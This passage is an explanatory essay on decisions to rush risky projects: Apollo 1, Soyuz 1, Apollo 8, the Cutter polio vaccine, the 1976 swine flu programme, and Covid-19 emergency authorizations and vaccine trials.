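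NASA told the Senate that the failings Phillips found had not led to the fire, and the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center says his report had little direct bearing on the disaster. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy were less sure, pointing out that the spacecraft had been on the production line during Phillips's visit and that nobody had found the exact source of ignition. A wiring fault from the factory is a plausible cause, but nobody has proved it.

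The review board's findings in 1967 were similar to Phillips's. The company delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes not yet made, and engineers ordered 623 more after delivery. The wiring was defective in design and installation, and investigators found a stray wrench socket inside the spacecraft. A 209-page revision of the test procedure came out at 5:30 p.m. the day before the test, too late for staff to learn it properly, although the board concluded that this had not contributed to the accident.

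NASA then redesigned the spacecraft. It greatly reduced the flammable material in the cabin, which the Senate committee considered the most significant improvement. It also fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, gave the crew emergency oxygen masks, and classed every test in pure oxygen as hazardous. A new flight safety office could examine designs and tests independently of the programme's managers. After burning full-size mock-ups, engineers chose a mixture of 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen for the cabin on the launch pad. They kept pure oxygen at low pressure for space, because adding a second gas there would have created other risks, including decompression sickness.

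The first Apollo crew flew in October 1968, about 20 months late. By May 1967 NASA had raised its estimate of the program's total cost by $472 million, or 2%, mostly because of the delay.

### Soyuz 1

Less than three months after the fire, the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in the first crewed Soyuz. It planned to launch a second Soyuz with three cosmonauts the next day, dock the two spacecraft, and have two of the men cross to Komarov's ship in spacesuits.

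The Space Review's *Fifty years later* recounts that none of the three uncrewed Soyuz launches had gone well. In November 1966 the first spacecraft pointed the wrong way during its return and was lost. In December the second was lost in an explosion that destroyed the launch pad. In February 1967 the third came down with a hole in its heat shield and had to be recovered from the bottom of a lake. An obvious next step was another uncrewed flight. Judging by the gaps between the first three, that would have taken about two months.

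The Soyuz program was under strong pressure not to wait. No Soviet cosmonaut had flown since March 1965, while NASA had flown ten Gemini missions. The leadership wanted something impressive around May Day, in the year of the revolution's 50th anniversary, and an uncrewed flight was unlikely to impress anyone. Most of the engineers consulted by Vasily Mishin, the head of the Soyuz design bureau, recommended going straight to a crewed flight. At least three senior men objected at various stages, but the majority outvoted them.

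Mishin complained in 1990 that his superiors had constantly hurried him, but denied that deadlines had led to mistakes. He said no supervisor would have approved the flight without being certain of his own system. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because small risks in each system add up. If a spacecraft has 50 essential systems and each works on 99% of flights, all 50 will work on only about 60% of flights. Systems can also interfere with each other in ways that separate checks don't reveal.

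On 14 April, engineers told the commission in charge of the flight about at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft, according to The Space Review. The next day Nikolai Kamanin, who ran cosmonaut training, wrote in his diary that he was not fully confident but saw no "sufficiently weighty grounds to object to the launch." This put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to wait. In March he had told Warsaw Radio that the Apollo astronauts had died because of unnecessary haste and that the Soviet Union was in no such hurry.

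Soyuz 1 took off on 23 April. Once it reached orbit, one of its two solar panels failed to open, leaving it short of power. The sensor that used the Sun and stars to point the spacecraft had fogged up, and exhaust from the small steering engines interfered with another sensor. Mission control cancelled the second launch and told Komarov to come home. His first attempts to return failed. On the 19th orbit, using a procedure he had never trained for, he lined up the spacecraft by watching the Earth's horizon, held it steady with gyroscopes in the dark, and fired the engine at the right moment.

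The main parachute then jammed in its container. A small parachute should have pulled it out, but the official investigation concluded that the pull had been too weak. The cabin was still at sea-level pressure while the opened container was at the much lower pressure outside, and the difference squeezed the container's walls inwards against the tightly packed parachute. The reserve parachute tangled with the small one, and the capsule hit the ground at about 90 miles an hour, killing Komarov.

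The Space Review explains that the earlier flights could not have revealed this fault, because two of the capsules never got as far as a landing and the hole in the third had let the pressure equalize. The parachute had worked in at least four drop tests, which the investigators attributed to chance. Some engineers blamed a rough, sticky surface inside the parachute container, because factory workers had supposedly baked the capsule's heat-resistant coating without first fitting the container. Mishin thought someone had packed the parachute badly. If the pressure or the rough surface was to blame, the second Soyuz had the same fault, and cancelling its launch saved its crew. Another uncrewed flight with a sealed cabin would probably have exposed the problem, even though none of the men who objected to the launch had suspected the parachute.

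### Which stories about Komarov are reliable?

Many popular accounts say that engineers listed 203 defects before the flight and that Yuri Gagarin, the first man in space and Komarov's backup, tried to stop the launch or take his friend's place. These stories come largely from a former KGB officer's recollections in a popular biography of Gagarin, which spread widely after its 2011 reissue. PBH Network's *Inside The Brutal Death Of Vladimir Komarov*, itself a weak source, reports that historians consider the book "rife with errors."

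The figure of 101 anomalies is better documented because it comes from Mishin's published diaries. It covers two spacecraft, and an anomaly can be anything from a faulty television link to a fault that could kill the crew, so neither number alone shows how dangerous the flight was.

However, Air & Space's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* reports that Chertok, by then Mishin's deputy, heard Gagarin express impatience to move on to crewed flights, and that Mishin's notes describe Komarov pressing for the same thing. Both men may still have had private doubts. Komarov is calm to the end in the surviving transcripts of his flight, which The Space Review studied. No credible recording supports another story, that he screamed and cursed Soviet leaders as he fell, and the antenna he would have needed was in the lines of the parachute that never came out.

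### Haste or habit?

Deadlines explain some of these dangers much better than others. The times below are rough estimates:

| Hazard | Main origin | Time needed for a precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd around a fuelled R-16 | Haste, and deference to Nedelin | An hour or less to clear the pad |
| High-pressure oxygen in Apollo 1 | Habit | A day or so to arrange a rescue team; months to change the gas |
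| Flammable material in Apollo 1 | Both | Hours to remove loose items; months to replace the rest |
| Slow hatch on Apollo 1 | A deliberate trade-off between risks | Many months for a new design |
| Defective wiring on Apollo 1 | Haste and poor management | Probably weeks or months |
| No successful test flight of Soyuz | Haste | About two months |

The best evidence that the schedule contributed to the Apollo 1 deaths is the November 1967 testimony of James Webb, the head of NASA. He said the redesign included some improvements that NASA had known about before the fire but could not have made "without major change in the whole schedule," and gave the removal of flammable material from the cabin as an example. But the crew might have died even on a slower schedule, because nobody with authority treated the test as dangerous. Extra months would have helped only if someone had used them to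 question the use of pure oxygen in the cabin. Sociologists later called a similar drift in the space shuttle programme normalization of deviance.

After Komarov's death, Webb asked whether cooperation between the two countries could have saved the lives already lost (Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership*). In 1961 a young cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, had died after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber, and the Soviet government kept it secret until the 1980s. News of his death might have alarmed NASA, but NASA already had reports of other oxygen fires, so one more may not have changed anything.

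The haste before Soyuz 1 is harder to defend. The engineers knew that all three test flights had failed, and a delay would mostly have caused embarrassment. The accident then kept Soviet cosmonauts on the ground for 18 months. The Senate committee thought an Apollo landing after 1969 would be "regrettable," and Brooke and Percy wrote that it would not be a political or technical disaster. Neither country could claim that people would die while it waited, as the wartime air forces could.

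### Two risks that paid off

NASA also saved time in ways that worked. It had originally planned to test the Saturn V, its Moon rocket, one stage at a time, with dummy stages on top. In late 1963 Mueller ordered the first flight to carry all three working stages and a spacecraft, an approach called all-up testing. Many of the rocket's engineers thought this was reckless. If the first stage failed, NASA would lose two expensive upper stages instead of dummies, but if it worked, the same launch could also test the upper stages and the spacecraft.

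The first two Saturn V rockets flew without crews. The first flew almost perfectly in November 1967, but the second, in April 1968, shook violently along its length. Two of its engines shut down early, and another failed to restart in orbit. Engineers traced part of the trouble to a fuel line that broke in a vacuum. In ground tests, air had frozen or liquefied around the line and damped its vibrations, which hid the weakness, much as the hole in the third Soyuz had hidden the parachute problem. The engineers reproduced the failure in a vacuum chamber, strengthened the line and used helium to damp the rocket's shaking.

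In January 1968 NASA still planned a third uncrewed flight. It skipped that flight, and in August George Low, who had replaced Shea, proposed sending the third Saturn V to the Moon with a crew. The lunar module, the craft that would land, was late, and waiting for it would have left the rest of the programme idle. There were also intelligence reports that the Soviet Union might soon send cosmonauts around the Moon. Apollo 8 left Earth on 21 December 1968, and its three astronauts circled the Moon ten times before returning safely.

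NASA's decision to put people on a rocket that had malfunctioned on its last flight looks uncomfortably like the decision to launch Soyuz 1, but NASA also had one nearly perfect Saturn V flight, and its engineers had tested their repairs. The same type of spacecraft had just carried the crew of Apollo 7 for 11 days, and its main engine had fired successfully eight times. NASA waited for those results before giving final approval in November. During the flight, controllers checked the spacecraft in Earth orbit before sending it to the Moon, and its path would have brought it back to Earth if they had decided against entering lunar orbit. These checks served as stopping rules, and NASA did not have to give up the December launch to include them.

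Apollo 8 was still a dangerous flight. Once in orbit around the Moon, its crew depended on a single engine to get home, and they had no lunar module to use as a lifeboat. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13's way to the Moon in April 1970, the astronauts survived by moving into their lunar module. The same failure on Apollo 8 would have killed all three men, and people would probably now cite that flight as another example of haste.

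## What went wrong with the hurried vaccines of 1955 and 1976?

A vaccine programme usually has a better reason to hurry than the Moon race had, because people may die of the disease while officials wait. In April 1955 the US government licensed the first polio vaccine within hours of hearing that it worked, and one company's vaccine then gave children polio. In 1976 the government began a programme to vaccinate the whole country against a new flu. The flu never spread, and officials stopped the programme when the vaccine appeared to be causing a rare form of paralysis.

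### How live virus got into the polio vaccine

Most people who catch polio have no symptoms, but the virus paralyses some people and kills a few. To make his vaccine, Jonas Salk grew large amounts of dangerous poliovirus and treated it with formaldehyde, which damages the virus's genetic material and protein shell. The damaged virus can no longer multiply, but it keeps enough of its shape for the body to learn to recognize it. Too much treatment makes the vaccine useless, and too little leaves live virus in it.

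Ideally, formaldehyde destroys the same fraction of the remaining virus each day. Suppose a tank holding a million doses starts with 10 trillion live particles, and each day of treatment leaves a tenth of them. After 13 days about one particle would be left, and after 16 days the chance that any remained would be 1 in 1,000. No test can find a single particle in a tank, so manufacturers had to measure the early decline and assume that it continued.

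That assumption was risky, because formaldehyde can destroy the virus more slowly as the process goes on. One likely reason is that some particles sit inside clumps or scraps of cell debris, where formaldehyde reaches them slowly. If clumps protected just one particle in a billion, the tank in the example would still contain 10,000 live particles, or one for every hundred doses. Testing the equivalent of 50 doses would miss the problem about 60% of the time, compared with less than 1% for 500 doses.

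### The Cutter incident

*Lessons from the Salk Polio Vaccine* (Juskewitch, Tapia and Windebank, 2010) recounts how the vaccine went from the key laboratory discoveries to a trial involving 1.8 million children in six years. On 12 April 1955 Thomas Francis, who had evaluated the trial, announced on live television that the vaccine was safe and effective. The government, under political pressure to release it, licensed it the same day.

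The manufacturers, Salk's laboratory and a federal laboratory had each tested every batch of vaccine used in the trial. After licensing, federal regulators relied mostly on the manufacturers' written reports. The trial had shown that carefully checked vaccine was safe, but not that factories would keep making it safely with less checking.

About two weeks later, doctors began reporting polio in children who had received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories of Berkeley, California. In most cases the paralysis began in the injected arm, which is unusual in natural polio. The government had Cutter's vaccine withdrawn on 27 April. On 8 May the surgeon general paused all polio vaccination, according to *Polio Vaccine* (2026), a history from the American Association of Immunologists.

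The response was quick, but about 400,000 people had already received Cutter's vaccine. Idaho, which normally had about 11 polio cases between April and June, had 88 that year, and investigators linked 84 of them to the vaccine, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026).

According to Time's *Cutter Verdict* (1955), the federal investigation found 79 polio cases among vaccinated children and 90 among their contacts, so more than half of the known victims had never had the injection. Six of Cutter's 17 lots accounted for the abnormal number of cases, and laboratories found live virus in three of those six. *The Cutter Incident* (Nathanson and Langmuir, 1963) later attributed more than 250 cases to the vaccine.

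The toll usually cited is 164 people severely paralysed and 10 dead. Fitzpatrick's (2006) book review, *The Cutter Incident*, gives 200 paralysed and 40,000 cases, most of which must have been mild. *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines to lower costs* lists 220,000 infections, but that appears to be the number of people exposed.

The investigators never discovered exactly why the virus had survived. They found no sign that Cutter had deliberately cut corners, but they found "fundamental weaknesses" in the government's safety tests. The government then enlarged its laboratory, required manufacturers to test much larger samples, and began examining samples of every batch itself.

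The US government could have kept the polio vaccine trial's stricter checks from the start. Polio in the United States peaked in late summer, so a few extra weeks of testing in April would probably have led to few additional deaths. The hurry also slowed the programme. By the end of the summer only 6.5 million children had been vaccinated, instead of the planned 20 million.

Cutter had to compensate victims even though it had not been negligent. Moir (2020), in *To Boldly Remember Where We Have Already Been*, treats this liability without fault as one of the incident's lasting effects. That liability helps explain why vaccine makers were so nervous about lawsuits in 1976.

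### From one dead soldier to a national programme

In January 1976 flu broke out at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey. One recruit refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had caught a flu normally found in pigs. Blood tests suggested that it had infected as many as 500 recruits, so it could evidently pass from person to person.

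The most detailed account of what followed is *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), which Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, wrote at the request of the next health secretary. It explains that experts blamed a similar virus for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, many of them young adults. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to this kind of virus. But only one person had died, at Fort Dix, and by early March nobody had found the virus spreading among people anywhere else in the world.

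On 10 March 1976, CDC's outside advisers met to discuss a vaccine. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but they did not compare their estimates. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, suggested making the vaccine but holding it in reserve. He asked at what stage of the preparations, and on what evidence, they would decide to stockpile the vaccine instead of using it. Nobody answered, and David Sencer, the CDC director chairing the meeting, did not pursue the question.

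Three days later Sencer finished a memorandum for the health secretary, David Mathews. He wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and called the situation "go or no go". He had a real deadline, because manufacturers grow flu vaccine in fertilized eggs and had just finished that year's supply. Farmers would soon slaughter the roosters needed to fertilize more eggs, and production could not then resume for several months. Sencer recommended making enough vaccine for everyone and vaccinating 213 million people in three months.

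Two days after that, Mathews told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976." He was treating as certain a pandemic that most of the advisers had thought unlikely five days earlier, with a death toll scaled up from 1918.

On 24 March, President Ford consulted a group of scientists that included Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed a rival polio vaccine. He asked whether anyone objected, and nobody spoke. Alexander had not been invited. Ford then announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child."

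Neustadt and Fineberg believe that Ford simply wanted to protect people, though many journalists suspected an election-year stunt. Ford also had little room to refuse. One participant in the White House discussions called Sencer's memorandum "a gun to our head", because it would leak if Ford turned it down.

### Why vaccination did not start until October

The government tested the vaccine on thousands of volunteers from 21 April, in the largest flu vaccine trials until then. By June the trials had shown that a single dose did not work well for children. One version gave many of them sore arms or fever, and a gentler version did not protect them.

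In March 1976 several scientists suggested testing two doses per person. The planners ignored them, although they could have called the same volunteers back for a second injection. They later had to run another trial, which did not settle the children's dose until November, when there was enough of the gentler vaccine for only one child in twelve. One company, Parke-Davis, also made several million doses against the wrong virus, and nobody noticed until June.

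Insurance caused a bigger delay. In 1974 a federal appeals court had upheld a $200,000 award to a child who developed polio after taking a vaccine, because the manufacturer had not given an adequate warning. Insurers refused to cover the swine flu vaccine because they feared similar awards and, even more, the cost of defending against huge numbers of baseless claims. The manufacturers then refused to bottle the vaccine. By late July, 100 million doses were sitting in bulk storage.

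Congress was reluctant to help until people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia began dying of an unknown lung disease. For a few days it seemed the disease might be swine flu. CDC ruled that out by 5 August, but Congress still passed the law, and Ford signed it on 12 August. Anyone injured by the vaccine would have to claim against the federal government, which could recover the money from a negligent company. The law took effect with the new budget year, so vaccinations began on 1 October.

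### The Pittsburgh deaths and the paralysis cases

On 11 October, three people over 70, all with heart disease, died in Pittsburgh soon after being vaccinated at the same clinic. Nine states suspended vaccination. Donald Millar, who ran the programme at CDC, pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day. If a million people of that age had the injection, 100 or more would therefore die within a day by coincidence.

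The investigation found no link to the vaccine, and the states soon resumed vaccinating. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that officials should have published such figures beforehand. CDC staff had discussed the problem, but officials feared that raising it would discourage people from getting vaccinated.

The next alarm, in the third week of November, was justified. A Minnesota doctor reported that a vaccinated patient had Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which weakness spreads up the body from the legs. Most patients recover, but some die. Denton Peterson, who ran the state's vaccination programme, called CDC, where a doctor showed no interest in a single case. Peterson searched the medical literature and found earlier cases after flu vaccination. Within a week he had found three more cases, one of them fatal, and CDC had heard of three in Alabama and then one in New Jersey.

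Those eight cases were weak evidence on their own. Doctors thought about 5,000 Americans developed the syndrome each year, so about 18 cases a week would be expected among 40 million people even without a vaccine. CDC therefore surveyed neurologists in eleven states and found that the syndrome seemed to be more common among vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine.

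By January CDC's figures suggested that vaccination raised the risk elevenfold, to about 1 in 105,000, with a 1 in 2 million risk of death. For 40 million people, that gives

40,000,000 ÷ 105,000 ≈ 380 cases

and about 20 deaths. If the 1 in 105,000 includes cases that would have occurred anyway, the excess is nearer 350.

The field trials could hardly have revealed this. A trial of 5,000 people would have had less than a 5% chance of including one case, and researchers would have needed more than 300,000 volunteers for a 95% chance. But Michael Hattwick, who ran CDC's search for side effects, told Neustadt and Fineberg that he had expected some neurological complications and thought Guillain-Barré was a likely one. CDC could have warned people of a possible rare nerve disorder without knowing the exact risk. In December, officials decided to stop the vaccinations partly because they could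 not put an unknown risk on the consent form.

The suspension also left old and sick people without protection against the ordinary flu, because manufacturers had mixed the remaining vaccine for that flu with the swine flu vaccine. After an outbreak in a Miami nursing home in January 1977, the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, released the combined vaccine for people at high risk. He also replaced Sencer.

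### Did making the vaccine have to mean using it?

Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticize Sencer for combining two decisions, whether to make the vaccine and whether to inject it. The egg supply set a deadline only for the first. By putting both into one proposal, Sencer gave the White House less than two weeks to consider vaccinating the whole country. He also left no later point at which anyone would have to reconsider in light of new evidence.

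They report that in July, as the insurance dispute dragged on, Ford did ask Theodore Cooper, the senior health official under Mathews, whether anything had changed. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability unknown. Most specialists thought it was becoming less likely every week, but calling the probability unknown left no way to show that it had fallen, so Ford carried on.

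Neustadt and Fineberg recommend deciding in advance what evidence would change the plan, as Alexander had asked. For example, officials could have waited to vaccinate until a second outbreak reached a certain size.

They make several other criticisms more briefly:

- Experts had too much confidence in theories based on only three pandemics.
- Some of the programme's supporters also saw it as a chance to promote preventive medicine.
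- Health officials tried to push politicians into what they thought was right, instead of laying out the uncertainties.
- Too few people questioned the scientific reasoning or the practical plans.
- Officials handled the press badly and did not consider what a failure would do to CDC's reputation.

In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defend their decision to act, arguing that health officials should prefer overreacting to underreacting when lives are at stake. They also point out that in 1918 a spring outbreak at an Army camp came months before flu became widespread in late summer, so a quiet spring in 1976 was not reassuring. This is a good defence of making the vaccine. The program would cost little compared with a pandemic, and waiting might have meant having no vaccine.

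Their case against stockpiling is also partly convincing. By June Sabin had come to favour stockpiling the vaccine and training local volunteers to give it quickly if the virus reappeared. Sencer's staff replied that flu would spread by air travel in less than two months, while vaccination would take two to three months, plus two weeks for immunity to develop. The staff study assumed that emergency clinics would close on Sundays, and one sceptical state health official said his state could have finished in six weeks. But even in the programme's busiest reported week, only 6.4 million people received the vaccine. At that pace, vaccinating 200 million people would have taken 31 weeks. Fear of a real pandemic would have speeded up vaccination, though perhaps not enough.

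Sencer and Millar do not really answer the criticism that nobody planned to review the decision, though they concede that starting vaccination because of the Fort Dix outbreak alone is open to "serious question and debate". Their claim that CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic is also unconvincing, because the second fact in Sencer's memorandum was that the virus was related to the one blamed for that pandemic, which he said had killed 450,000 Americans.

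There were also options between vaccinating everyone and waiting. Britain planned to vaccinate people at high risk and keep a small stockpile, and Canada's advisers recommended vaccinating about half the population. Either course would have exposed fewer people to the vaccine's side effects while still providing some protection.

A review in September 1976 would not have slowed the American swine flu programme, because no American could get the vaccine before October. By then the southern hemisphere's flu season was ending without a swine flu outbreak, and officials could have used the remaining weeks to decide whether healthy adults still needed the vaccine.

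## What does emergency authorization leave out, and how did it perform in Covid-19?

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could let doctors use an unapproved drug or vaccine if there was good reason to think it might work. In March 2020 the agency used this power for hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that turned out not to help Covid-19 patients. Later that year it asked vaccine makers for much more evidence than the law required, and the vaccines it authorized saved a great many lives.

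### The legal test

Congress created the emergency use authorization (EUA) in 2004, after the anthrax attacks of 2001. The health secretary must first declare that an emergency justifies such authorizations. The FDA can then authorize a product that meets four main conditions, according to the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*:

- The disease is serious or life-threatening.
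- It is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective".
- The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
- There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

Since 1962, a manufacturer seeking full approval has needed "substantial evidence" that its drug works. The definition, quoted in the Fourth Circuit's *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972), is "adequate and well-controlled investigations", which in practice usually means one or two large trials. Vaccines need a licence under a separate law, but the FDA expects similar evidence for them. For an emergency use authorization (EUA), it considers such trials only "if available". In 2017 guidance, the FDA acknowledged that the EUA standard, "may be effective", requires less evidence than approval.

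Once a product is authorized, the law also allows the FDA to require data on whether it works, but doesn't oblige it to. Where practicable, the FDA must arrange for someone to monitor side effects, and must make sure patients know that the product is unapproved and that they can refuse it. The FDA may also waive the usual manufacturing rules.

The FDA issued more than 400 Covid-19 EUAs in about 13 months, for products from ventilators to vaccines. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) note that the kinds of evidence behind them varied. So the quality of an authorized product depended heavily on how much evidence the FDA chose to ask for.

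### Hydroxychloroquine and the RECOVERY trial

On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine for hospital patients who could not join a trial. President Trump had been promoting hydroxychloroquine, but the evidence consisted of laboratory tests and a few small studies. In the best-known study, doctors in Marseille gave the drug to 26 patients and left six of them out of the results. Three of the six had gone into intensive care, one had died, one had left hospital and one had stopped taking the drug because of nausea.

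Doctors could already prescribe hydroxychloroquine, because the FDA had approved it for malaria and lupus. The EUA mainly released donated pills from the national stockpile, but it also looked like an official endorsement.

Meanwhile, British researchers had started RECOVERY, a trial that tested several possible treatments at once. It enrolled its first patient on 19 March, nine days after they drafted the plan. Hospital staff filled in a short online form, and a computer randomly assigned each patient to usual care or to usual care plus one of the drugs. The researchers took many outcomes from health service records, so even overwhelmed hospitals could take part.

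By early June, researchers had found that hydroxychloroquine was very unlikely to have any worthwhile benefit. Of the 1,561 patients who received it, 27.0% died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of the 3,155 who had usual care, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The FDA revoked the drug's emergency use authorization on 15 June.

The next day, the RECOVERY team announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, had cut deaths among patients on ventilators from 41.4% to 29.3%, or about one life saved for every eight treated. It did not help patients who could breathe without extra oxygen and may have harmed them. Doctors had disagreed about steroids for years, and without random assignment it would have been hard to tell which patients the drug helped.

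The FDA repeated its mistake that summer when it authorized convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of recovered patients' blood, on 23 August, according to the Federal Register. More than 70,000 Americans had already received plasma through a programme with no comparison group. In January 2021 the RECOVERY trial stopped enrolling patients to test plasma because early results showed no benefit. In the full results, from about 11,600 hospital patients, 24% died with or without it. If American doctors had randomly assigned a sixth of their plasma patients, they could have had a trial of the same size months earlier. Later studies suggested that plasma rich in antibodies could help some people if they got it early. The American programme was poorly designed to show that too.

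### How the vaccine developers saved time

A new vaccine usually takes around ten years, but developers spend much of that time raising money and waiting for results before they start the next step. In 2020 they also had a head start because research on two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had shown which protein to target. Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna used messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making that protein, so they could design their vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January.

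| Step | Usual course | Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal tests | Mostly before human trials | Partly in parallel with them |
| Phases 1 and 2: dose and common side effects, in dozens and then hundreds of people | One after the other | Overlapping |
| Phase 3: protection, in thousands of people | Often several years | Full size, with first results in under four months |
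| Follow-up before a decision | Usually six months or more | A median of two months |
| Large-scale production | After good results | Before any results |
| FDA review | About a year | About three weeks |
| Manufacturing checks | Required | Required |

Early production saved months and put money at risk rather than patients. The US government helped pay for Moderna's development and manufacturing. It also ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion but would pay only if the vaccine was authorized, so Pfizer bore more of the risk itself. If a vaccine failed, its doses would be thrown away. This is roughly what happened to the German company CureVac, which had large orders but withdrew its vaccine in 2021 after a trial found it only 48% effective.

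The manufacturing checks mattered too. In March 2021, tests revealed that a Baltimore factory had contaminated up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with ingredients for another vaccine. None of those doses reached the public, unlike Cutter's contaminated polio vaccine in 1955.

Running animal tests and human trials in parallel shifted some risk onto volunteers. Researchers worried in particular that a vaccine might make the disease worse, as a vaccine against another respiratory virus had done in infants in the 1960s. But the first trials gave the vaccine to only a few dozen people at a time, who knew they were testing something new.

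### The dispute over two months of follow-up

FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (October 2020) recommended that vaccine makers run at least one large phase 3 trial showing efficacy of 50% or more, with the lower end of the margin of error above 30%. The data should cover well over 3,000 vaccinated people followed for at least a month after their last dose. There should also generally be at least five severe cases of Covid-19 in the placebo group, to help show whether the vaccine made the disease worse.

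The most controversial recommendation was a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, meaning that at least half the participants had to be followed for that long. CBS News' *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election* described this as a wait until two months after the trials were completed, which would have taken much longer.

Even so, the requirement ruled out an authorization before the presidential election on 3 November. Pfizer's large trial had begun on 27 July, with doses three weeks apart, so its first volunteers could not reach two months after their second dose until mid-October. RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) describes reports that the White House had blocked the stricter guidance. On 6 October the FDA included the same advice in papers for a public meeting, then issued the guidance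 itself a few hours later. Roll Call reported that Trump called it "just another political hit job".

The FDA had good reasons for the delay. Most vaccine side effects begin within about six weeks. The extra time would also show whether protection lasted beyond the body's first reaction to the injection. Krause and Gruber (2020), in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, argued that public confidence would depend on how rigorous the evidence was, including the length of follow-up. Some of the agency's outside advisers thought two months was too short, according to FDA slides (2020).

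In the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, about 43,400 people received either the vaccine or a saltwater placebo. The main end point was Covid-19 with symptoms, confirmed by a laboratory test, at least seven days after the second dose. There were 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. As the groups were almost the same size:

efficacy = 1 − (8 ÷ 162) ≈ 95%

Allowing for the margin of error, the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine's efficacy was between about 90% and 98%. The FDA authorized it on 11 December 2020. A week later, the agency authorized Moderna's vaccine, which had an efficacy of 94% in a trial of about 30,000 people.

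Pfizer had its first efficacy results on 8 November and applied on 20 November, once it had the required two months of safety data. The rule therefore delayed the application by at most 12 days after those results. The full delay may have been longer, because Pfizer had planned to look at the data after 32 cases. It dropped that plan after discussions with the FDA and left samples untested for several days. By the time it tested them, there were 94 cases.

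A few weeks' delay may have led to more deaths, since more than 1,000 Americans were dying each day by mid-November. But there were few doses at first, and Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of Americans willing to be vaccinated had fallen from 72% in May to 51% in September. Authorizing a vaccine days before the election, on less evidence, could have deterred many more people from getting vaccinated than the early doses would have protected.

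### Myocarditis and blood clots

About 20,000 people received the vaccine in Pfizer's trial, which, like the swine flu trials of 1976, was too small to reveal very rare side effects. Longer follow-up would not have helped much with side effects that appear within days, so officials had to look for them after public vaccination began.

In spring 2021 Israeli doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, in young men who had received the Pfizer vaccine. American reports later put the rate at about 1 in 9,400 second doses in boys aged 16 and 17. A more active search in Israel found about 1 in 6,600 among males aged 16 to 19. Most patients recovered quickly. The trial in 12- to 15-year-olds could hardly have detected the problem, since it vaccinated only about 1,100 children, roughly half of them boys.

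A longer gap between vaccine doses seems to reduce the risk of myocarditis. Canada and Britain had used longer gaps to stretch their supplies, but US officials did not suggest eight weeks for young men until February 2022. By then most young men who wanted the vaccine had already received both doses.

The AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines used a modified adenovirus, a type of cold virus, to carry genetic instructions into cells. In rare cases they triggered antibodies that caused dangerous blood clots. The United States paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in April 2021 after six cases among 6.8 million doses, and resumed it ten days later with a warning. By the following spring officials had confirmed 60 cases, or about one per 310,000 doses, and nine of them were fatal. The FDA then restricted the vaccine to people who could not or would not take another one.

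The risk from AstraZeneca's vaccine was higher. British figures suggested about 1 case in 50,000 among people under 50 and 1 in 100,000 among older people, and nearly a fifth of the patients died. In April 2021, when infections in Britain were low, statisticians at Cambridge compared this risk with the benefit over 16 weeks:

| Age | Intensive care admissions prevented per 100,000 people | Serious clots caused per 100,000 people |
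|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 |

Britain therefore offered younger adults a different vaccine and kept giving AstraZeneca's to older people. This was better than ignoring the clots or withdrawing the vaccine altogether, but it was possible only because Britain had other vaccines.

### Sputnik V and the Ebola ring trial

Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, after trials in 76 people and before its large trial had begun. In February 2021 the developers reported an efficacy of 91.6%, although outside scientists found inconsistencies in the figures and could not get the underlying data. Trials in 76 people were too small to show whether the vaccine worked that well. Mass vaccination did not start until December 2020, so the early registration gained Russia little beyond the claim to be first. It may also have damaged trust. By mid-2021 fewer than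 a fifth of Russians had received a first dose of any vaccine.

Researchers in Guinea had already shown in 2015 that they could test a vaccine while using it to fight an epidemic. Whenever doctors confirmed a case of Ebola, the team listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts. They then decided at random whether to vaccinate this "ring" of people immediately or 21 days later, and gave nobody a placebo.

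The researchers counted cases from the tenth day, because anyone who fell ill sooner had probably caught the virus before the vaccine could work. They found no cases among people vaccinated immediately and 16 in the rings where vaccination was delayed. With so few cases, the true efficacy could have been as low as 69%, but the result was strong enough for the team to stop delaying vaccination in July 2015. The trial needed only a few thousand people because it concentrated on those most likely to catch Ebola.

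But it came too late for most victims, as the epidemic had killed about 11,000 people by then. The vaccine had protected monkeys in 2005, but there was little money to test it in humans. Small safety trials in the years before the epidemic would have saved more time than any shortcut during it.

### Were regulators too slow?

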